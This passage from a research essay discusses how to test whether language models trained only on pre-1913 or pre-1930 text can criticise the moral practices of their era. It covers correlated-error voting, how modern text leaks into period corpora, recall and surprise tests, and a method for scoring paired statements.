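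In generalisation, the model answers questions by combining facts that no single expert knew all of, such as who founded a company and where that person was born. A model with a billion parameters answered 34 percent of these questions correctly, compared with 20 percent for a rule based on simple word statistics. Its accuracy rose above 60 percent when it wrote out the intermediate step. Preliminary tests suggested that larger models would do little better.

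This comes closest to extension, where one author may supply the principle and another the facts. But Abreu and colleagues gave their model up to 80,000 worked examples of the same kind of question, each with a known answer. They note that their taxonomy doesn't cover "skill discovery", where rejecting a shared premise presumably belongs.

### Voting on a shared error

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose that 101 judges answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, which has the probability

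P = Σ C(101, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to k = 101

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of 101. If each judge is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If each judge is right 40 percent of the time, the majority is right only about 2 percent of the time, and adding more judges makes it worse.

When most writers of a period defend the same immoral practice, pooling their opinions makes the mistake nearly certain. Denoising a model in this way would therefore make it produce defences of the practice more reliably.

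The judges could also be right on most questions and still fail on the ones that matter here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who share evidence, language and concepts tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of 101 writers has a 70 percent chance of being right on three quarters of moral questions, and a 30 percent chance on the rest, where their shared assumptions mislead them. Each writer is then right 60 percent of the time. The majority is right on almost all of the easier questions and wrong on almost all of the misleading ones, so it is right about 75 percent of the time, rather than the 98 percent it would reach if the writers' errors were independent. A million writers would do no better. The majority's remaining errors come almost entirely from the period's shared assumptions, and those are the errors a critic of the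 period would need to find.

Correlation makes a group behave like a smaller one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates the effective number of independent judges as

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of only 0.1, 101 judges are worth about nine independent ones. A majority of nine independent judges who are each right 60 percent of the time is right about 73 percent of the time.

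Kohli applied the formula to nine language models from seven developers. The models judged how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from or contradicts it, and Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the most common answer among 100 people. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the figure above about 2.6. The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0 percent of the time, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8 percent. In a simulation with independent errors, the majority was right about 94 percent of the time.

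A majority vote can reject a correct answer that some members of the group gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A dissenter's good argument could disappear from a period-trained model's answers in the same way.

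These experiments measured modern models, but there are reasons to expect strong correlation among the writers in a historical corpus too. Newspapers reprinted one another's reports, and textbook writers borrowed from earlier textbooks. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, review earlier work showing that one highly influential source can limit a group's accuracy however large the group becomes. In their own simulations, networks dominated by a few well-connected members produced more correlated votes and less accurate majorities.

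Polling several period-trained models would not avoid the problem, because they learn from many of the same digitised books. Better models might agree even more, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes.

### Models rated against people and ethicists

People often rate the moral judgments of modern language models above those of humans. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations higher than human ones, without knowing which were which. The human evaluations came from undergraduates, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to style.

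Researchers at the Wharton business school tested GPT-4 against a stronger opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. They used 20 of Appiah's published questions and answers, and showed GPT-4 a sample of the column so that it would write in a similar style. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice* (2023) reports that online raters preferred the model's advice in 311 of 517 choices. Experts preferred it in 61 of 110, which is not a significant difference. The experts were 13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

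In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues later compared GPT-4o's advice with Appiah's on 50 dilemmas from the same column. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The 900 raters saw no significant difference in nuance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

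We would expect all of these results from aggregation and good writing. A model that states the common view clearly, and leaves out the oddities of any one adviser, should please raters who hold that view. The raters also belong to the same era as the training text. A panel of white Americans in 1850 might well have marked down an adviser who approved of interracial marriage. High ratings therefore cannot show that a model has extended a principle or rejected a shared premise, and an answer that did so might score badly.

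Other studies find that models exaggerate some common tendencies. People often prefer doing nothing to acting, even when the outcomes are the same, and PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes models that showed this bias more strongly than people did. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with the people's but differed clearly in 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate good acts as better, and bad acts as worse, than people did. Both the stronger bias and the more extreme ratings could result from sharpening a majority view or from post-training, and the ratings might also partly reflect how the models used the scale.

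The wording of a moral problem can also help a model answer it. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare answers from six models with answers from members of the public. On published moral scenarios, four of the models were significantly better than the public at identifying what mattered morally. The researchers then wrote new scenarios that avoided morally loaded words and included irrelevant details. Three of the models did significantly worse than the public on these. The study estimated that raters would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to the human one about 53 percent of the time on the published scenarios and 41 percent on the new ones. The published scenarios may also have been in the models' training data, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

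Kilov and colleagues included professional philosophers in the second comparison, and they did no better than the public. The raters were laypeople, so either expertise in moral philosophy made little difference to these answers or the raters could not recognise it. Neither possibility supports using popular ratings to measure moral insight. Prompts for period-trained models should describe a practice in neutral terms, because calling cages "cruel" already tells the model what is wrong with them.

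### Choosing practices to test

Slavery is a weak test of whether TypewriterLM, or any other model with a 1913 cutoff, can go beyond its corpus. Britain legislated to end slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, the United States abolished it in 1865, and Brazil did so in 1888. By 1913 most English-language writers who discussed slavery condemned it, so a model that does the same is repeating the majority view.

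Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, offer a way to screen topics by date. They used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each word based on the words that appear near it. For each decade from 1800 to 1999, they measured whether a word's numbers were closer to those of words for virtue or words for vice, using a corpus of about 850 billion tokens from Google Books. "Slavery" started near the boundary and moved towards vice, with a drop around the 1860s. An experimenter could look for practices that moved towards vice mainly after a model's cutoff, and can safely use later text to choose them as long as none of it enters the model's training.

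These curves are only a first filter. They give one average per word and decade, so they can't distinguish a period without critics from one where a few critics wrote against a large majority. Words can also change meaning, as "gay" did in the 20th century.

A suitable practice is one that most writers of the period accepted and described in enough detail for a reader to know its effects. Compulsory sterilisation is a candidate for talkie. The US Supreme Court upheld it in 1927, but the English writer G. K. Chesterton had published a book against eugenics in 1922, so a general condemnation from the model might earn only the dissent grade. An experimenter testing for extension would need a narrower question that neither side had discussed.

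It would also help to choose practices with a wide range of dissent shares. The experimenter could then plot how often a model condemns each practice, at a temperature of 1, against its dissent share. For an imitator the two should rise together, so a practice that the model condemns much more often than this trend predicts would deserve a closer look, even if the arguments are old.

### Estimating the dissent share

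To estimate the dissent share for a practice, an investigator needs to know the words that period writers used for it. Someone studying the dismissal of women teachers who married would search for phrases such as "resign on marriage" and "married women teachers", and for common scanning errors in those phrases. The investigator then draws a random sample of the passages found, and at least two people label each one as defending the practice, opposing it or merely describing it.

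Suppose the sample has 1,000 passages, of which 700 describe the practice, 280 defend it and 20 oppose it. The dissent share is 2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3.1 percent. Among only the passages that take a side, it is 6.7 percent. Both figures are worth reporting, because a prompt that asks for an opinion resembles the passages that take a side. If passages vary much in length, the investigator should also weight them by token count.

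If fifty newspapers printed the same editorial, a model may have trained on it fifty times, so every copy counts when the investigator measures the share of training text that dissents. The copies still represent one writer's judgment, so they should count once when the investigator estimates how many independent judgments were available to aggregate.

A random sample can't prove that nobody objected. If none of 1,000 passages opposes a practice, the true share could still be as high as 0.3 percent, or 120 passages out of 40,000. Before awarding the extension grade, the investigator should search for the model's argument, using words an opponent might have chosen, and check the works of dissenters known to historians. The search should also cover arguments about similar practices, because the model may have changed only the subject of an old argument.

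### Scoring by the corpus's own conflicts

One way to mark a model's moral answers is to look for value conflicts, where the corpus endorses both a principle and a practice that are incompatible given facts it also accepts. Asking whether people today agree with an answer is the easiest method, but it would reward a model for modern text that leaked into its training data, and it assumes that present opinion is correct.

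The dismissal of married women teachers shows how this could work. In the 1920s, many school authorities in Britain and the United States dismissed women teachers who married, although people also commonly held that posts should go to the best-qualified candidate. Some British authorities had employed married women during the First World War, so there was evidence of how well they taught. Defenders replied that a married woman had a husband to support her. By that reasoning, the authorities should also have dismissed men with private incomes, but they generally did not.

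Before running the model, the experimenter would collect quotations for the principle, the practice and the facts. An answer would then earn credit for noticing the conflict, using the facts correctly and dealing with the argument about husbands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about voting, that there must be a standard of correctness independent of how the group decides, though a society could construct that standard if it did so before the decision. Writing the scoring rules in advance similarly prevents the experimenter from adjusting them to fit the model's answers.

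The model could also resolve the conflict by concluding that schools need not hire on merit. One possible rule is to prefer the answer that leaves more of the corpus's other judgments intact. Abandoning merit would also undermine the period's case for civil-service examinations and medical qualifications, whereas ending the dismissals would require fewer changes. A model that abandoned merit should still get credit for identifying the conflict.

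Under this standard, a model will sometimes score highly for a conclusion that most people today would reject. For example, if a corpus condemns needless suffering in animals and also records that some people lived healthily without meat, a model could score highly by using both to argue well against eating meat. The test set should include some questions like this. It should also include apparent conflicts that a relevant difference between the cases resolves, to catch a model that condemns everything.

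Marking thousands of answers by hand would be slow, but using a language model as the judge would bring in that model's own modern values. Narrow questions reduce this risk, because a judge model is less likely to be wrong about whether an answer mentions men with private incomes than about whether the answer is wise. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in modern models, uses detailed criteria of this sort. It compared judge models with human experts on 7,176 answer-criterion pairs. It calculated agreement separately for five categories, such as answers from a particular model, and used the lowest result so that a good average would not mask a bias.

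Scoring by value conflicts has two weaknesses. A period's moral views may be consistent and still wrong, leaving no conflict to find. The method also depends on which quotations the experimenter selects, and someone who already knows how history turned out may pick those that point to the later view. Historians who have not seen the model's answers could check the selection, and a synthetic corpus with planted conflicts would avoid selecting from history. Rejecting a premise needs a different standard, because a premise that everyone shares may conflict with nothing else they wrote. The experimenter would have to find evidence against it in the corpus, such as the missing dodos, and decide beforehand how much evidence a reasonable reader would need to reject it.

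## Checking whether modern values have leaked in

When asked about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an early version of TypewriterLM, the model with a 1913 cutoff, wrote that the act "abolished segregation in the USA and expanded freedom of choice". This leak is obvious because the act was passed after the cutoff. If the model had written only that ending segregation would give people more freedom, an experimenter might have given it the extension grade.

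Luo and colleagues traced the answer to a probable source, the Journal of the US House of Representatives. The journal began in 1789, and a library's record for a serial can use the year it started as the main date. A filter that relies on that date lets in every later volume, including one that credits Martin Luther King and the civil rights movement with the act.

Leakage usually makes a model more critical of its era than period text alone would, because later writers condemned many practices that earlier ones accepted. On some subjects it has the opposite effect. Many writers of 1913 wanted to ban alcohol, for example, and leaked text from after Prohibition would make a model less critical of drinking. On segregation, leakage would clearly make a model more critical, so it could explain why a model criticises segregation but not why it fails to. Talkie defended segregated teaching even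 though some text from after 1930 had leaked into its corpus.

### How later text enters a corpus

Serials are a particular problem for moral tests because they include parliamentary journals and law reports, in which people argue about policy. They also leak plain facts, and TypewriterLM probably learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918 from *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882.

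Some dates are wrong. Alex Liu, who built the classical Chinese model described in *Lüshi-1840*, at first dated many books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines. This rule put the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557. Liu wanted a corpus that ran up to 1840, but the result had very little text from after 1644 and some scattered twentieth-century material. Szymon Kocur, who built the Polish models described in *Wieszcz-XIX*, checked 3,978 documents from outside Poland's digital libraries. Thirteen were scans from a lending collection of modern editions, and checking the date field had caught none of them.

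A catalogue may also date a work correctly even though the edition contains later text. Levine and colleagues mention old books with modern introductions and footnotes. After Liu rebuilt and cleaned the Chinese corpus, one medical classic still had 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. Translations raise a similar problem. One Polish library classifies books by the period of the original work, so Kocur's filter let through 79 translations still in copyright and 11 volumes of Proust translated in the late 1930s. A later translator can soften an old book's language about servants, women or foreigners, and no date in the text would reveal the change.

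Libraries and scanning companies add ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses to historical texts. TimeCapsuleLLM, for example, produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". Such phrases show that some modern text got into the training data, but they have little to do with morality. Scanning software may do more harm. Levine and colleagues found that newer systems built on language models transcribe old pages more accurately than older software but tend to insert modern facts.

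### Tokenizers, instructions and judges

Before training, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens. It learns from a sample of text which character sequences to treat as single tokens, so a tokenizer built on modern web pages might have one for "internet". Luo and colleagues avoided this by building a tokenizer with 32,000 tokens from their own corpus. This is probably the least important way for modern values to leak in, because a model learns nothing about how to use a token that never occurs in its training text.

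Instruction data, the example questions and answers used in post-training, matters more. GPT-1900's chat version learned from answers that modern models had written freely. Removing facts from such answers does not remove values. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes a filter in which a small OpenAI model reads each example and keeps only those that mention no real events, people or dates, so the sentence "Every person deserves equal respect" would pass.

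Talkie's first instruction examples came from old manuals, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 later judged its replies. Levine and colleagues trained talkie towards the replies Claude preferred, and Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The team then trained it on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. After this kind of training, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters wrote in lists, as modern chatbots often do. The ratings measure only instruction-following, so they don't show whether Claude's preferences also changed talkie's moral views.

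Luo and colleagues tried to close this route with lexically grounded instruction tuning. They take a passage p from before 1913 and accept a reply y only if

every word of y belongs to V(p) ∪ A

where V(p) is the set of words in the passage and A is a short list of function words, such as "the" and auxiliary verbs. Any number in the reply must also occur in the passage. A program discards replies that break the rule, with allowances for inflected forms and scanning errors. Claude Opus then wrote questions to fit 1,000 of these replies, and human reviewers checked the questions for modern knowledge. The team also trained TypewriterLM to write such questions itself, which gave them a second set of 287,860 pairs.

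The rule keeps out words such as "sexism", but a reply can still change the meaning of the passage. For example, if the passage is "Women should never have the vote that men have", the reply "Women should have the vote" passes the check because it uses only words from the passage, yet it reverses the author's view. Modern models also had other kinds of influence. Claude decided what the first 1,000 questions would ask, and a judge model ranked the candidate replies, so it could have favoured humane ones. The rule doesn't seem to make the answers much worse. GPT-4o-mini preferred answers from the TypewriterLM version tuned on the smaller set over GPT-1900's 46.5 percent of the time.

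A modern model used as a judge can also distort the results of an experiment on a clean model. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that Claude models gave a lower probability that the "AI bubble" would burst when the user mentioned investing in Anthropic than when the user mentioned OpenAI. Judges can also differ widely on moral questions. Kocur gave five modern models the same written definition of prejudice and 301 passages generated by the Polish models. The strictest judge classified 39.9 percent of the passages as prejudiced and the most lenient 6.3 percent, so an experimenter who used only one of these judges could report either figure.

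### Testing for knowledge of later events

If a model has read about an event, it should assign a higher probability to a description of it. The usual measure is surprise in bits per byte:

BPB = −Σ ln p / (B ln 2)

As in the pretraining score, p is the probability the model gives each token. B is the description's length in bytes, which for English text is roughly the number of characters. Dividing by ln 2 converts the sum to bits, and dividing by B makes scores comparable between models that split text into different tokens. For a 100-byte description, a sum of 83.2 gives a score of 1.2.

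Luo and colleagues applied this measure to HISTORY-EVENT, a set of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 drawn from Wikipedia's timelines. The chat version of talkie averaged 1.32 bits per byte on events up to its cutoff and 1.87 on later ones, a ratio of 1.42. Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model from Meta, showed no such rise for early twentieth-century events. The jump is good evidence that most later text is missing from talkie's corpus. However, a small amount of leaked text would hardly change an average over hundreds of events.

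The researchers also tested recall directly. They described each event and asked the model whether it knew of the event, and to explain it and give the year. They dropped 196 events whose descriptions contained a year, then kept the 1,744 that Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite could explain and date correctly. The same Gemini model marked the answers by two standards. The strict standard required the right year and correct information beyond the description, while the relaxed standard required only some correct information beyond it.

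| Model (tuned versions where available) | Surprise, later events ÷ earlier events | Earlier events recalled, strict / relaxed | Later events recalled, strict / relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1.42 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM (larger instruction set) | 1.32 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1.42 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1.35 | 0.2% / 1.2% | 0.0% / 0.1% |
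| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.19 | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

A low figure in the last column is weak evidence against leakage if the model also fails on events before its cutoff. TimeCapsuleLLM gave no correct answers about later events, but it gave almost none about earlier ones either. Dividing the relaxed figure for later events by the one for earlier events roughly corrects for this. The result is about 1.7 percent for talkie and 3.0 percent for TypewriterLM, which reverses their order. Both estimates depend on fewer than ten correct answers, some of which may have been lucky guesses.

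Talkie scored 0.0 percent on the strict test, yet it has certainly learned from later text. Levine and colleagues asked it who was president of the United States in 1936 and what important laws he had signed. Its answer named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed the National Recovery Act, the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act. A writer in 1930 might have guessed that Roosevelt, then governor of New York, would become president, but could not have named these laws. Talkie also got some details wrong, such as dating the Agricultural Adjustment Act to 1935 instead of 1933. A strict test can miss a leak when the model reproduces later text inaccurately.

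The team had tried to prevent this with a classifier that looked for anachronistic word sequences and rejected whole documents. They attribute the Roosevelt answer to the 13-billion-parameter model in one part of their article and to the earlier 7-billion-parameter version in another. Either way, they report that the larger model has also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Documents about the United Nations could easily have introduced post-war ideas about race and human rights too.

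The Chinese model passed these tests even though its corpus contained later text. Liu measured the model's surprise at the annals of an official history compiled between 1914 and 1927, and divided each score by a modern model's score on the same passages to allow for their difficulty. This relative surprise was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820, compared with 0.99 to 1.01 times for four general-purpose modern models. Liu then searched the corpus for signs of later text that the cleaning rules had not used, such as Japanese dates, and found at least four books that were probably written after 1840, along with many later prefaces and notes.

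### Why these tests miss values

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that social values from after 1913 may have leaked into TypewriterLM without affecting their tests. They note that finding such values would require drawing out particular answers from the model and judging them. Values are harder to date than events. For example, the sentence "No child should be kept out of a school because of her colour" could come from 1850 or 1990.

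The amount of leaked text can also be too small for a factual test to detect. Kocur estimates that between 0.04 and 0.38 percent of the Polish corpus is later text from the library of literary works. Suppose 0.2 percent of an English corpus is later text, and the corpus has 40,000 passages about a practice. If later writers discuss the practice as often as earlier ones, about 80 of those passages are leaks. If all 80 are critical and none of the period passages are, the share of dissenting passages rises only from zero to 0.2 percent. But any one of the 80 could contain an argument that the model repeats and appears to have reached by its own reasoning.

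Expert readers have trouble with this task too. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked three experts whether passages written by AI models were plausible for a writer in 1914. Two experts agreed 79.4 percent of the time, but much of that agreement would have occurred by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.55. The experts found it especially hard to decide how prejudiced a passage had to be to suit the period.

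### Training a modern model on old text

Training a modern model further on old books would cost less than building one from scratch, and the result would be more fluent. Underwood and colleagues tested whether it would also remove the model's hindsight. They first asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A second model, trained to guess when a text was written, mostly dated the continuations to the twenty-first century. Giving GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one did not help.

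Retraining GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 period passages appeared to work much better. The researchers measured the difference between the dates guessed for its writing and those guessed for real period prose, where zero means the two distributions are identical. The retrained model scored 0.002, while GPT-1914, a small model the researchers had trained from scratch on books from 1880 to 1914, scored 0.006. The test therefore ranked the retrained model slightly better, even though its original training data included the modern web.

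Human readers were harder to fool. The researchers retrained GPT-4o-mini on period passages about subjects that people now understand differently, such as the disease beriberi or places outside Europe. They then gave experts four answers to the same question and asked which one came from a period source. The experts picked the real passage 56 percent of the time and the retrained model's answer 30 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for each if they had been guessing. Training a model to copy a period's style evidently doesn't remove everything it learned from later text.

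*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tried the same approach on a larger scale. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on text from each century from the 13th to the 21st. Preparing the text added further modern influence. They had another language model, Mistral-7B, correct scanning errors and put old English into modern English. They also used GPT-4 to select about 3,000 modern question-and-answer pairs that seemed timeless and free of moral opinions.

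The models' scores for moral concerns such as harm, fairness and loyalty stayed similar across all nine centuries. Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable. But the scores would also stay similar if Llama 3's original training had survived in every copy, and this experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. The researchers concede that the models have only a limited ability to reflect historical values, and one sample answer suggests why. Asked how God and the king are related, the 13th-century model replied that in many monarchies the king is "often considered to be appointed by God", which is how a modern textbook might describe other people's beliefs.

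### Four checks for leaked values

The easiest check is to date a model's moral vocabulary. Kocur wrote short sentences in period style and measured the largest Polish model's surprisal at the last word or phrase. Surprisal averaged 0.89 bits per byte for 14 period terms, such as "telegraph", and 3.95 for 14 terms from after 1918. Some of the later terms were words Kocur had used to filter the corpus, so he repeated the test with 14 later terms he had not used, including "penicillin", "radar" and "supermarket". These averaged 4.00, so the result did not depend on the filter's word list.

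An experimenter could do the same with moral terms that appeared after the cutoff. "Sexism" would be suitable for talkie because the word came into use in the 1960s. Low surprise would suggest leakage, but high surprise wouldn't rule it out. The Polish phrase for "Second World War" scored only 0.73 because each of its words was ordinary in 1900. "Equal pay for women" would probably pass for the same reason.

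Another check is to compare models with different cutoffs against the date when opinion on a practice changed. Suppose writers turned against a practice during the 1930s. Of the five Ranke-4B models, those with cutoffs of 1913 and 1929 should then accept it, and those with cutoffs of 1939 and 1946 should begin to criticise it. If the 1913 model were as critical as the 1946 model, the likely cause would be something they share, such as instruction data or a misdated book in every corpus. Liu showed that timing can be informative, using two Chinese models with 294 million parameters. Both learned from the same corpus, except that one also received court records and other books from after 1820. The two models predicted the annals almost equally well in every decade up to the 1810s, and their results began to diverge in the 1820s, where the added records start.

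A more direct method is to remove the suspect text and retrain. The experimenter searches the corpus for passages that resemble the model's criticism, deletes those from after the cutoff, trains a model from scratch on the remaining text and asks it the same questions. If the criticism disappears, the model probably depended on the leaked passages. The experimenter also needs a control model trained after deleting the same amount of unrelated text, since two training runs can produce different answers by chance. Retraining is affordable for small models. Kocur's largest model, with 349 million parameters, took about 93 hours to train on one rented processor and cost about $67. Retraining a model of talkie's size would cost far more.

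The experimenter can also contaminate a corpus on purpose. They would train copies of the model on data that includes later text condemning the practice, at levels of, say, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 percent, and measure how often each copy's answers condemn it. Suppose 30 percent of answers do so at the 0.1 percent level, compared with 2 percent for the original model. The original's training data is then unlikely to contain a hidden leak of that size and kind. If even the 1 percent copy never condemns the practice, leakage is a poor explanation for any criticism the original produces.

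Liu's comparison is a version of this experiment with a single dose. The added text made up 2.7 percent of the corpus and lowered the ratio of later to earlier surprise from 1.33 to 1.16. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, because the ratio changed by only 0.005 when Liu trained the uncontaminated model a second time. But the dose was at least seven times the residue that Kocur estimates for the Polish corpus. The effect was also on knowledge of court history, and there seems to be no published experiment of this kind on moral judgments.

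### What strict filtering can remove

Filtering more aggressively reduces leakage but can delete genuine dissent from the period. Kocur read passages containing a phrase similar to "Polish People's Republic" and found that political agitators had used it between 1905 and 1907, decades before Poland came under communist rule in 1945. A filter that treated the phrase as a sign of post-1945 text would have deleted those radicals' writing. Other false alarms included a 1908 loan that ran until 1968 and a 1905 comic story set in 1953.

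This error probably affects dissenters more than other writers. They often describe a future society, and their terms become common if their cause succeeds, so their work can look too modern for its date. Rules that exclude undated texts may also remove their work, because people who print illegal pamphlets have good reason to leave off the date and the publisher. Liu excluded 825 books that he could not date and notes that this biases the corpus against poorly documented genres.

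A model trained on an overfiltered corpus will look less critical than its era was. An experimenter might then blame the model's size or reasoning, when the filter had removed critical arguments from its training data. To guard against this, the experimenter can keep the rejected documents and estimate the share of dissent in them and in the final corpus. Kocur published the full list of exclusions and kept 249 doubtful documents in the corpus, listing them for review. An experimenter could also train one model on a strictly filtered corpus and another on a loosely filtered one. If only the second model criticises a practice, reading the documents that the strict filter removed should help show whether the criticism came from the period or from later.

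## Separating an absent view from a poorly expressed one

Before training TypewriterLM to answer questions, Luo and colleagues asked it about 576 events from before its 1913 cutoff. It gave correct information about 6.1 percent of them. After they tuned it on about 1,000 examples of questions and answers, it managed 20.5 percent, or some 80 more events. So few examples could hardly have taught it that much history, so the pretrained model probably knew about most of those events but failed to produce the facts when asked. By the stricter standard, which also required the right year, talkie's score rose from 2.9 percent to 34.5 percent after post-training. (Talkie's instruction data included encyclopedias, so some of that gain may be new knowledge.)

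Experimenters can easily make the same mistake about values. If a model's output never criticises a practice, the model may have learned no objection to it, or the test format may have kept the objection from appearing. Experimenters therefore need to know what the model can express on any subject before drawing conclusions from an absence of moral criticism.

### How capable the models are

Luo and colleagues gave the period-trained models two standard multiple-choice tests, ARC and HellaSwag. ARC has school science questions, split into an easy set and a harder one called Challenge. In HellaSwag, the model has to pick the most sensible ending to a description of an everyday activity. Guessing would score about 25 percent on either test.

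| Model | Parameters | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 33.9% | 22.9% | 28.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.22 billion | 30.3% | 22.0% | 25.9% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL (OpenAI, 2019) | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
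| Qwen3-4B (Alibaba, 2025) | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

On ARC-Challenge the three smallest models did no better than guessing, so if one of them fails to notice a conflict between a principle and a practice, that is very weak evidence about its values. Talkie is clearly the most capable of the group, but on HellaSwag it only matches a 2019 model with about an eighth as many parameters.

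The language of the tests accounts for part of the gap between TypewriterLM and Qwen3-4B. Luo and colleagues first removed the HellaSwag questions that needed modern knowledge, leaving 5,362 on topics such as cooking, fishing and family life. TypewriterLM's score barely changed, from 36.1 to 36.2 percent. They then had Claude rewrite 2,048 questions from this set in the prose of the 1800s. TypewriterLM's score rose to 40.0 percent, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2 to 54.0 percent. Rewriting cut Qwen's lead from 30 points to 14, but about three quarters of the change came from Qwen doing worse. Talkie, by contrast, improved slightly when modern topics were removed, and the old-fashioned style made no significant difference to its score.

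Talkie's modern twin is a better comparison than Qwen because it matches talkie in architecture and training compute. Levine and colleagues found that talkie did worse than the twin on average. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on core language understanding and numeracy. So talkie's defence of segregated teaching is unlikely to come from a failure to follow a plain English question. Talkie could still be too weak to reason through several steps, an ability these tests hardly measure.

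### Direct questions

The easiest way to find out a model's view is to ask for it, but the answer depends on how well the model follows instructions. Luo and colleagues tested this with 263 prompts whose instructions a program can check, such as a required length. By their strict standard, the chat version of talkie followed 22.6 percent of the instructions and GPT-1900 followed 15.4 percent. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well language models represent the past, found a similar weakness in talkie's chat version. The chat version did better than talkie's other versions at writing free-form answers, but it appeared to struggle with the complexity of even fill-in-the-blank questions.

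The published analysis of talkie's racism and sexism, by Polay and colleagues, relies on direct questions of this kind. It quotes the reply about the Black professor and another that a woman "is inferior to a man intellectually". The historians attribute such replies to a corpus probably dominated by white, male and elite writers, so that the model represents the past "in the voice of its narrowest slice". They can't measure how dominant those writers are because the talkie team has not released a list of its sources. Five months before the release, Farr asked Levine and Radford what the corpus would include and exclude, and reports that they showed only vague interest.

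The analysis shows that talkie can produce bigoted replies and that a casual user gets no warning about whose opinions these were. It does not report how often talkie produces such replies, whether rewording the prompt changes them, or whether talkie can also produce the opposite view. These omissions matter little for the historians' complaint about releasing such a chatbot to the public, but they matter a lot for explaining why the model fails to criticise its era.

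After the release, the talkie team added a second model that checks each message and, if it classifies the message as inappropriate, hides it behind a "Show it anyway" button. The filter doesn't change talkie itself, but a researcher who collects replies from the website and leaves out the hidden ones will lose the most prejudiced answers, so talkie will look milder than it is. Running the downloadable model avoids this.

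Post-training can also change a direct answer, since Claude's ratings helped to shape talkie's replies. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the team as hoping to eventually use its own pretrained period models as judges instead. Until then, the chat version's answers to direct questions need support from methods that work on the pretrained version.

### Scoring paired statements

A model that answers questions badly still assigns a probability to every possible continuation. An experimenter can write one statement criticising a practice of the era and a matching one defending it, then compare their probabilities without asking the model to write anything. Luo and colleagues scored ARC in much the same way, by attaching each candidate answer to the question.

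For a context c, the comparison is

D(c) = ln p(critical ending | c) − ln p(approving ending | c)

Suppose the context is "The board dismissed Miss Hale because she had married. This was", and the endings are "wrong" and "right". If the model gives them probabilities of 0.004 and 0.010, D is about −0.92. The negative value may reflect approval of the dismissal, or only that "right" is more likely than "wrong" after "This was". After a neutral context, such as "The clerk gave his answer. This was", the probabilities might be 0.002 and 0.010, giving a D of about −1.61. Subtracting this neutral value from the first D leaves +0.69, which means the dismissal has doubled the odds of "wrong" against "right", even though the model would usually still give an approving answer to a direct question.

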